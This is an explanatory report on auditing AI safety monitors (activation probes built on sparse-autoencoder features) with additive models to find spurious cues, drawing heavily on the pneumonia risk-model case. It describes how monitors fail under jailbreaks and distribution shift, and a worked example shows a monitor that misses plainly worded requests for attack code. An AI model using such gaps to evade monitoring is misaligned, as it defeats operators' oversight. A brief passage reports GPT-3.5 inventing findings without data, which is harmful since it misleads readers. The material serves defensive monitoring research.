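# Reading Additive Models of Internal Features to Find Spurious Cues in AI Safety Monitors

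## Safety monitors, internal features and additive models

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations for misuse or misbehaviour. When the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the reply, send the conversation for a closer check or take some other protective step. A monitor can do well in testing by detecting an incidental trait that the attacks in its training data share, such as a style of formatting. It will then miss attacks that lack the trait and flag harmless text that has it.

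One proposed check is to build the monitor as an additive model on the AI's internal features. The model's score is a sum of curves, each depending on a single feature, so a person can plot each curve and judge whether that feature should affect the score. Statisticians have used additive models for decades as a readable alternative to opaque ones. The features come from sparse autoencoders, a tool from recent research on the inner workings of language models.

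### Monitors and probes

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input.

Google runs probes on Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which studied prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Developers also train models to refuse such prompts, but current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone. A second language model could read every conversation, but if it were about as capable as the first, it might double the cost of running the service. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the monitored model already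 computes to answer, and adds only a small calculation. The best probes in the study performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The simplest probe they tested is linear. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, it computes

s = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations, and b is a constant. The score s is in log-odds: the logarithm of the probability that the prompt is harmful divided by the probability that it is not. A score of 0 means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score back into a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a chosen threshold. Kramár and colleagues also tried a version with two thresholds, in which the probe settles the clear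 cases and a language model takes the uncertain ones in between. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars.

The main weakness they found was distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is used on. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New probe designs handled long prompts, but only partly handled multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The subject matter makes this harder because requests for help with an attack look much like requests for help defending against one.

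Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier reaches 1. When the test and training prompts come from the same collection, they share its quirks, so a high AUC is little evidence that the classifier will hold up under distribution shift.

### Spurious cues and confounders

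A spurious cue, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and it fails when the data change. Suppose a team trains a misuse monitor on harmful prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, most of them written as role-play scripts, and on harmless prompts from ordinary office work. Role-play formatting separates the two sets almost perfectly, so the monitor learns to rely on it. In use, it flags a novelist drafting a scene and misses an attacker who asks plainly. This problem affects probes in practice, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) studies why detectors of malicious input built on hidden activations fail to generalise.

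A confounder is a factor that influences both a feature and the label, which can make the feature look like a cause of the label when it isn't. Persistence is a plausible example. Users determined to get dangerous help keep trying after a refusal, so their conversations are longer as well as more likely to involve a harmful request. A monitor trained on such data will give longer conversations higher scores, even though length itself does no harm. Unlike the role-play cue, this association might well hold in deployment, and the monitor could stay accurate on average while scoring patient, harmless users too high. It would be a mistake to infer from the curve that cutting conversations short would reduce misuse. In a famous medical case, a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

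### From activations to named features

Plotting how a monitor responds to one raw activation would be nearly useless. A single coordinate of a language model's activations tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the curve usually can't be tied to one concept. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) states in a footnote that additive and linear models are interpretable only if their input features are.

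A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what these networks are good for, give the common form, which in simplified notation is

z = ReLU(TopK(W(x − a) + c))

x′ = Vz + d

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The encoder, in the upper line, subtracts a constant list a, multiplies by the matrix W and adds another constant list c. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and the multiplication measures how far x points along it. TopK then keeps the K largest results and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result is z, the list of feature values. The decoder, in the lower line, uses only z to produce x′, an approximation of x. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to make the squared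 difference between x and x′ small. An older variant drops TopK and adds a penalty on the total size of the values in z, which pushes most of them to zero without fixing how many can stay nonzero.

The list z is usually longer than x. For example, *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE for the language model Llama 2 7B with 32 times as many features as activations, and at most 192 of those features could be non-zero at a time. SAEs are made sparse because a large body of text covers a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence involves very few. When the network can use only a few features to describe each token, it often learns features that each track one concept. Early examples included a feature for Arabic text and another for citations in scientific papers.

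Training does not name the features. To name one, researchers collect texts in which its value is high and others in which it is low, and ask a language model what the high ones have in common. They test this description by having a language model predict from it alone where the feature is active, and score it by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wrote each description from 10 documents and tested it on 50 more. The testing model guessed how strongly each document activated the feature. In the main experiments, the team compared detectors that used all features with detectors that used only features for which the guesses had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual activations.

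Such names are not fully reliable. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of models that predict the outcomes of clinical trials, found that 46 per cent of the SAE features it examined passed a standard naming test on one task, and 25 per cent passed a harder test. The figures were 25 and 7 per cent for the network's original neurons, and 20 and 4 per cent for random directions. The SAE features did clearly better, but more than half of their names still failed the easier test. A name can also pass the test and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of a sample of their features had descriptions that were too broad to some degree.

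A monitor evaluates whole texts, but the SAE produces feature values for each token. Xiong and colleagues and Dugan and colleagues therefore both take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.

Translating activations into features loses some information because the SAE reconstructs them imperfectly. Peng and colleagues review a comparison over 113 classification tasks in which classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform classifiers that used the raw activations. They respond that the comparison tested SAEs on concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. One use they list is finding spurious correlations in existing predictive models. The ability to find unexpected concepts seems the right standard for judging SAEs when the goal is to find shortcuts, because a team that already suspects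 a cue can test for it directly.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a monitor, y is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise, so E[y], the expected value of y, is the probability of harm. The function g converts that probability to log-odds. The x's are now the feature values for a whole text, and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve showing how much one feature adds to the score at each of its values. Because each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's value, plots of all the shape functions together show exactly how the model computes its score. This makes it a glass-box model, meaning that a person can read its computation from its parts without a separate explanation method.

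A linear probe on SAE features is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line, fᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ. The formula then becomes b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which is the score of logistic regression. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this form to detect malicious prompts and reports each feature's contribution as its weight times its value. In one example, a jailbreak that opens as a creative-writing game, the classifier gives a probability of 0.896 against a threshold of 0.5, so b and all the contributions add up to about 2.15 in log-odds. The ten largest contributions include three features for role-play framing, one for a request about making energetic materials and one for instructions to ignore safety guidelines. The paper counts the role-play features among the attack signals the classifier correctly identified. A sceptical reader could call them a shortcut, and the contributions alone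 are not enough to tell which view is right.

With a straight line, every unit of activation adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the line can't represent an effect that starts only above a certain activation, levels off or reverses. A curve can represent these patterns, which helps with auditing as well as accuracy, because an odd shape can itself be a clue to a spurious cue and a straight line would hide a dip or jump.

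### How the curves are fitted

Two methods dominate. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, describe the method as round-robin boosting: it improves one feature's curve a little, moves to the next feature, and keeps going round. In more detail:

1. The program divides the range of each feature into bins. It starts every curve at zero and sets b to the log-odds of harm in the training data.
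2. For every training text it computes the error that remains, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the current predicted probability.
3. It grows a small tree that predicts these errors from the first feature only. The tree cuts the feature's range at a few points and assigns one value to each piece.
4. It multiplies those values by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the first feature's curve.
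5. It recomputes the errors, repeats the procedure for the second feature and so on to the last, and then returns to the first. It stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, or after a set number of rounds.

Each tree is a step function of one feature, so the sum of a feature's trees is also a step function. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) writes this sum as a lookup table with one constant per bin. The low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering. It also means that the model tends to divide an effect between two features that rise and fall together, although other divisions could fit the data about as well. EBM software usually adds a few pairwise terms, which are functions of two features, to capture effects that neither feature has alone.

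A neural additive model replaces the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature. Each network takes in its feature's value and outputs that feature's contribution. Agarwal and colleagues used, among other designs, networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. For each batch of training examples, the program runs every feature through its network, adds the outputs and b, converts the sum to a probability and compares it with the label. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts all the networks at once rather than one at a time. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves and can miss real jumps in the data, so Agarwal and colleagues devised a hidden unit whose output changes sharply with a small change in input. This unit needed regularisation (penalties and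 random omissions during training) to prevent overfitting.

After fitting, they shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero and adjust b to match. Positive values then raise the probability above the baseline and negative values lower it. They overlay curves from several training runs on shading that is darker where there is more data. A curve's shape is not very reliable where the runs differ or the shading is faint.

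Additive models can be nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones. On a task of predicting deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues compared models by the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric related to AUC in which 1 is also perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.791, the neural additive model 0.830 and the EBM 0.835. An unrestricted neural network scored 0.832, and boosted trees free to combine features in any way scored 0.844. Letting each feature's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line closed most of the gap between logistic regression and the boosted trees, the best opaque model.

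Hospital records contain tens or hundreds of features, however, and an SAE has many thousands. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found that neural additive models slow down beyond about a thousand features, and they add that a large number of curves is unmanageable for a human reader anyway. Pruning helps by removing terms. Dahlmann and colleagues fitted an EBM with 379 terms to data on the progress of a nerve disease, then used the LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weak terms to exactly zero, and kept 19 terms with little change in error. But pruning by predictive power keeps a strong shortcut as readily as a genuine signal, and an auditor may miss a weak shortcut in a model too large to read.

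### A worked example

A hypothetical monitor flags requests for help with cyberattacks. It has three SAE features, a constant b of −2.0 (a probability of 12 per cent) and an alarm threshold of 50 per cent. The table gives the three curves as steps, in log-odds.

| Feature | Value 0 | Above 0, up to 2 | Above 2, up to 5 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for working attack code | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
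| Role-play formatting | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Defensive security wording | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

A user sends a role-play script in which a character must recite attack code. The code feature has the value 4, the role-play feature 7 and the defensive feature 0. The score is −2.0 + 1.6 + 2.6 + 0.2 = 2.4, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)), or 92 per cent, so the alarm goes off.

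Suppose the same user asks for the code directly, without the script. Only the role-play value changes, from 7 to 0, and the score becomes −2.0 + 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.5. This gives a probability of 38 per cent, so the monitor does not flag the request. A third prompt, unrelated to computers, asks the AI to play the captain in a pirate story. Its score is −2.0 − 0.4 + 2.6 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 60 per cent, so the monitor flags it.

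The curves for attack code and defensive wording go in the directions their names suggest, but the role-play curve is suspicious. It climbs 2.9 points from one end to the other, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 18. Nothing in the meaning of "cyberattack request" explains why role-play should count for nearly as much as asking for attack code. An auditor who saw this curve could predict the second and third results without running the monitor.

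The role-play feature is suspect but not proven spurious. Attackers do use role-play, so the feature might be useful in some settings. The auditor can check by collecting harmless role-play and plainly worded attacks and measuring the monitor's errors on each. The auditor can also edit the model by setting the role-play curve to zero everywhere. The pirate story's score then falls to 10 per cent, and the scripted and plain requests for attack code both score 45 per cent. Both requests are now just below the threshold, which suggests that the monitor relied on the role-play script to catch attacks at all, and that it needs at least a lower threshold and probably better training data.

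### What a curve licenses in each of three uses

In the example, the additive model was the monitor. It could also imitate an opaque monitor or be used to audit a dataset. The same plot supports different conclusions in each role.

When the monitor is itself an additive model, a feature's curve shows exactly how that feature affects the monitor's score. If the curve rises with role-play, more role-play raises the score by the amount shown, whatever the rest of the input contains. The curve doesn't show what the feature does inside the AI. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models from the inside, points out that a probe can extract information the model never uses. Xiong and colleagues give a stranger example from RAGLens, their detector of answers that stray from the documents a language model was given to work from. One of its features, in the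 model Llama 3.1 8B, tends to be active just before the model invents a number or a date, and the detector's curve for it rises steadily. The researchers tested the feature on a passage about someone whose age the source never mentioned. With the feature set to zero, the model made up an age of 25. When they forced the feature up, the model instead wrote "of an unspecified age". They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that it may be about to hallucinate. The rising curve describes the detector correctly, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that the feature causes the inventions.

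Imitation means training the additive model on the scores of an existing opaque monitor instead of human labels. The resulting curves describe only the imitator. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, point out that there are almost no theoretical guarantees that a simple substitute represents the complex model it replaces. The auditor therefore has to measure agreement, and overall agreement can overstate how closely the two models match. Dugan and colleagues did something close to imitation when they rebuilt an opaque detector of AI-written text as a sparse logistic regression on features of its own activations, though they trained it on the true labels. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the original had an AUC of 0.925 and the rebuilt version 0.910. Yet at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human texts, the original caught 78 per cent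 of the AI-written ones and the rebuilt version caught 64 per cent. In genetics, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, likewise used a suite of readable models, including additive ones, to explain the predictions of AlphaGenome, an opaque model of DNA sequences. A suspicious curve in an imitator is a reason to test the opaque monitor on that cue, but only the test can show whether the monitor relies on it.

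In a data audit, the additive model is trained on the dataset's labels, so its curve for a feature shows how that feature relates to the labels in that dataset. A spurious cue found this way could mislead any classifier trained on the data, but the audit cannot show that a given monitor relies on it. In the best example, Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on a benchmark of human and AI-written peer reviews. Every detector scored almost perfectly, which they took as a sign that something was making the task artificially easy. Many of the strongest features were very narrow, responding to a single word such as "thorough" or to a punctuation or formatting mark. One formatting feature, for "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and in 11 by humans. Dugan and colleagues decline to call such features spurious outright, because a quirk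 that AI text shows consistently across contexts may be fair evidence. That argument is weaker for a misuse monitor, because an attacker can change formatting at will.

### What researchers have tried on monitors

Linear additive models are in use on real monitoring tasks. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses one as a safety monitor for malicious prompts, and *HalluSAE* (2026) fits a sparse logistic regression to selected SAE features to detect hallucinations. Other methods use readable features without summing their contributions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) flags toxic text with a rule over a small set of features that are active more often on toxic examples. *GateWatch* (2026) combines named features in small logical circuits, arguing that additive rules become hard to summarise when many features contribute.

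RAGLens also fits full curves to internal features. Xiong and colleagues ranked SAE features by mutual information (how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label), kept the top 1,000 and fitted an EBM to them. Across two models and two datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. The EBM beat logistic regression, so the bends in the curves carried real information. It also beat a neural network and boosted trees that were free to combine features, so a plain sum seems to lose little for this task. RAGLens detects invented facts, which are a milder kind of misbehaviour than a cyberattack or a deliberate lie, but an additive safety monitor would be built the same way.

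RAGLens also failed in a way that an audit should explain. When trained on AggreFact with Llama 2 7B, the detector had an AUC of 0.83 on AggreFact's test examples but 0.53, barely better than chance, on another dataset, RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to AggreFact covering a single kind of task, but a shortcut in AggreFact would produce the same drop. Reading the curves might help tell the two explanations apart, but Xiong and colleagues used them to explain the detector's decisions, not to look for shortcuts.

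No published study appears to have fitted such curves to the readable internal features of a misuse or deception detector, had people search the curves for spurious cues, and then checked on new data whether the suspect curves marked real failures.

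## The pneumonia risk model and the clinicians who read its curves

The closest thing to such a study comes from medicine. Researchers fitted an additive model to the records of pneumonia patients, read its curves and found several that would have made the model dangerous to use. The case is evidence by analogy, since the model predicts deaths from medical facts rather than misbehaviour from an AI's internal features. But the model did well on test data partly because of patterns that would mislead anyone who acted on its predictions, and a monitor could have the same flaw.

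### The 1990s project and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large project at several institutions to evaluate machine learning in medicine. One task was to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on the project, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, his 2015 paper with Lou and colleagues, describes what happened.

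The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

A doctor would expect the opposite, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The features described the patients but not their treatment, so the rule linked the low death rate to asthma itself.

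A prediction like this can be accurate and still be a bad guide to treatment. The asthma patients' low death rate depended on intensive care, but the project was meant to decide who needed hospital care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients or dropping the asthma feature, but they worried because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could then rate them as low-risk without anyone noticing. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC. The regression model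 had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

### The 2015 model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9 per cent) died. Its 46 features include medical history and findings from physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and reported that the patients came from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

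Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They fitted it to 100 random resamples of the training data, averaged the results, and used the spread among the 100 versions to draw each curve's error bars. A second model added terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. They compared both models with logistic regression and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

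| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a form of boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairwise terms | 0.858 |

The table omits the 1990s neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which makes them roughly level with the additive models. Using a readable model therefore sacrificed little or no accuracy.

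Nothing in the table shows the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care, so treating asthma as protective improves a model's AUC.

### Asthma, chest pain and heart disease

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two levels, and the lower one is for patients with asthma. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that a history of asthma cuts the odds of death by 20 per cent after adjustment for the other features. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9 per cent, the predicted risk falls to 8.9 per cent. The change is modest, but it is in the wrong direction for deciding who can safely stay at home.

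The 2015 team already knew about asthma, so finding it again was mainly a confirmation. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had missed. In the later analysis, they lowered the odds by 18 per cent and more than 30 per cent respectively. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, that people with these conditions may get care earlier and doctors may treat them more aggressively. They did not test this explanation, and they proposed to remove or edit the two terms only if further investigation supported it.

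The pneumonia model also learned to associate a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway with lower risk, according to Caruana's slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The slides don't give the size or specific cause of either effect. Prompt, intensive treatment is again the likely explanation for heart disease, since doctors have good reason to be cautious when a pneumonia patient has a weak heart. If so, the model poses the same danger, because it would advise less care for patients whose low risk depended on that treatment.

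These terms need no correction for some purposes. Caruana notes that the unedited model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. The model needs repair only when a hospital uses it to decide on that care. The curve is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't judge it without knowing what decision the score will be used for.

Logistic regression would have shown all of these yes-or-no effects just as well, as it did for asthma in the 1990s. The additive model has an advantage only with features that take many values.

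### Age and other measurements

The age curve is flat at −0.27 in log-odds up to age 50. It rises slowly until the mid-60s and then quickly, passing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. This nearly doubles the odds of death between 50 and 86. Any doctor would expect the general shape, but Caruana and colleagues found several details that needed an explanation.

The curve has a small jump at 67, where the error bars are fairly narrow, so the jump may be real. Many patients would have retired at about 65, and retirement could change how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they went to a doctor, which matters because antibiotics work well against pneumonia when patients get them early. The curve jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, possibly without realising it. But the error bars are wider there, and the jump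 could be an accident of the data. The researchers suggested training on another sample to see whether it persisted.

After age 100, the curve goes down. Caruana and colleagues attribute the drop to mild overfitting, because very few patients were over 95 and a flat line would fit within the error bars. They also suggest that people who live past 100 may be unusually hardy.

In his slides, Caruana generalizes from the jumps and warns that sudden changes at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. Unlike the body, insurance rules and treatment habits can change abruptly on a patient's birthday. If patients over 85 die more often partly because doctors treat them less aggressively, a hospital that takes their high risk scores to mean they are hopeless cases will repeat the neglect. The drop in risk after 100 could also do harm, by making a very frail patient look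 safe enough to send home.

Other curves showed how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The hospitals had apparently treated everyone in that range as normal and entered a zero, which is the value for 91 per cent of patients. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function, also has many zeros, and a zero lowers the predicted risk. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result reflects the doctor's judgment. A model that relies on these zeros would lose the signal in a hospital that tests everyone.

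These details depend on the fitting method. When Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with smooth curves instead of steps, the general trends remained but much of the detail disappeared, and the model's accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues propose two ways to repair the asthma term. An editor can set it to zero, which leaves the average score unchanged because every curve averages zero over the training patients. The editor can also redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, as it does in patients who get no special care. To correct the drop after age 100, they require the age curve never to fall, using an algorithm that replaces neighbouring steps with their average wherever the later step is lower.

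An expert who redraws the asthma curve has to choose the new value, because the data can't provide it. Hospitals treated most of the asthma patients intensively, so the records contain little evidence of how many would have died without that treatment. The test set can't confirm the choice either, because its asthma patients received the same intensive care. A correct repair will therefore tend to lower the AUC on the test set.

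Editing one curve is also not enough when several features carry the same signal. For a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease, the estimates above multiply the odds of death by 0.80 and 0.82, or 0.66 together, a reduction of 34 per cent. Deleting the asthma term leaves the reduction from lung disease in place. If both effects come from intensive treatment of people with breathing problems, the edit removes only about half of the error. The editor would have to find every feature that reflects such treatment, possibly including wheezing and chest pain, and some of them may also carry real information about how ill the patient is.

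Dropping the asthma feature before training can hide the problem, because the fitting procedure would shift some of the asthma effect to related features, slightly distorting several curves that would still look reasonable. Caruana therefore advises keeping a suspect feature in the model during training, so that it absorbs as much of the bias as possible, and editing its curve afterwards. This works best when the feature does absorb the effect. Caruana and colleagues caution that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining curves, which is one reason they refuse to interpret any curve causally.

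### Round-number thresholds in later hospital data

People noticed the odd shapes in the pneumonia model's curves by eye. Lengerich and colleagues automated the search. Guidelines often tell doctors to begin a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. If the treatment works, patients just past the threshold can do better than patients just short of it, even though their underlying illness is slightly worse. This produces a sudden jump in the risk curve, or a peak followed by a fall.

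To test for a jump, the program replaces the step at a threshold with a straight slope between the neighbouring values and compares how probable the recorded deaths are under each version. To find a reversal, it looks for places where the curve changes direction. It reports peaks but not valleys, because a valley is usually the healthy range, with higher risk on both sides. The team fitted each model to 100 resamples of the data to see which effects were stable.

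In the pneumonia data, the risk of death fell once creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, went above 5 milligrams per decilitre. Risk also rose sharply when systolic blood pressure dropped below 80. The team then applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records spanning three decades at a Boston hospital. The versions contained 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

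Some effects faded over time. In the oldest records, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps later smoothed out, which Lengerich and colleagues take as a sign of better practice, though a jump at 80 persisted in all three versions. Other effects lasted or grew. In all three versions, the risk from high blood sodium started to fall at 150 milliequivalents per litre, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, risk peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and dropped sharply above that.

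These findings have better support than the explanation for chest pain in the pneumonia model, because the newest MIMIC data include treatments. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose steeply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Patients received more water and electrolytes at the sodium level where their risk began to fall. Lengerich and colleagues say that it would take prospective studies to prove that the treatments caused the drops in risk, and they warn that some jumps may come from ranges with few patients. Still, a risk model with these drops would rank a patient with severe kidney failure as safer than one with moderate failure, and a hospital that assigned treatment by that ranking would withhold dialysis from the patients who were alive because of it.

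A jump in a misuse monitor's curve could likewise reflect a human rule. For instance, if the people who built the training set had discarded harmless prompts over a certain length, the curve for length might rise suddenly at that length.

### How well people read the curves

Experts read the pneumonia curves, and some of them had helped invent the method. Other people do less well, and their difficulty is mostly in judging the curves rather than reading them.

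*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant test. The researchers trained an additive model on MIMIC records to predict deaths in hospital and showed eight of its terms to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. Four terms were curves of one feature, and four were colour maps of two features. The researchers had picked half of the eight terms for agreeing with medical knowledge and half for contradicting it. Each doctor watched a ten-minute video about the method, answered questions about each term and decided whether the final model should include it.

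The doctors read individual values correctly 91 per cent of the time. They also correctly answered 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the terms, such as whether risk was lowest at a certain breathing rate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They typically said they were "certain" that they understood the terms. But they hardly agreed on which terms to keep. Hegselmann and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Some doctors accepted a questionable curve and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others rejected anything that conflicted with their medical knowledge.

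That result is a problem for auditing by inspection, because the purpose of an audit is to decide which curves to keep or remove, and here the decision depended on who was asked. The study is small, with twelve doctors and eight terms, and the question about including a term was open to interpretation, as Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a team that audits a monitor would need to agree beforehand on what counts as grounds for removing a curve.

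In *Interpreting Interpretability*, a paper from the same year, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who build models. They gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and planted or pointed to six common problems with the data or the model. Six participants had an additive model, and the other five had boosted trees with SHAP, a tool that explains an opaque model by dividing each prediction among the features. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing.

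One of the planted problems resembles the recording errors in the pneumonia data. The researchers had changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One participant with the additive model saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two education features contained the same information, a duplication that makes editing unreliable.

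Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the additive model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those with SHAP, and with less mental effort. About half of each group saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced suspicion, and they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real plots. Overall, only 18 per cent of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness.

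Experience seems to help, since more experienced participants in the survey were less inclined to favour deployment when the plots made no sense. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 23 data scientists using SHAP plots and found that novices let the plots guide their exploration, whereas experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively. An auditor who writes down what a curve should look like before seeing it can more easily notice that it looks wrong.

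### Language models as readers

Language models can read far more curves than a person can, and they have broad medical knowledge. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tried this with GPT-4 on the pneumonia data. They converted each curve to text, as a list of ranges with the value and error bars for each, and asked GPT-4 to describe the curve and point out anything surprising. GPT-4 took the curves one at a time and then combined its notes into a ranked list for the whole model. The full model, at 43,592 tokens, would have exceeded GPT-4's 32,000-token limit, but the longest single curve took only 2,345.

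GPT-4 found several patterns that human readers had found or would later study. It flagged the fall in risk at high creatinine levels and suggested that very sick patients might receive more aggressive care. It also noticed negative values for albumin, a blood protein, which are physically impossible and point to a data error. But its list of the most surprising features left out asthma and chest pain, the patterns that mattered most for patient safety. It included systolic blood pressure because risk fell as pressure rose, which probably should not be surprising, since dangerously low blood pressure is a well-known sign of severe illness.

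Log-odds are easy to misread. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it correctly read 0.29 from the age curve and converted it to a 57.2 per cent chance of death. They accept this answer as correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the score, so the calculation leaves out the baseline. With the dataset's overall death rate as the baseline, the risk is about 14 per cent.

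The language model may also recall what others have written instead of reading the curve. When the researchers gave the older GPT-3.5 the same kind of request without any curves, it invented five "surprises" about pneumonia patients, with explanations. GPT-4 replied that it had nothing to interpret.

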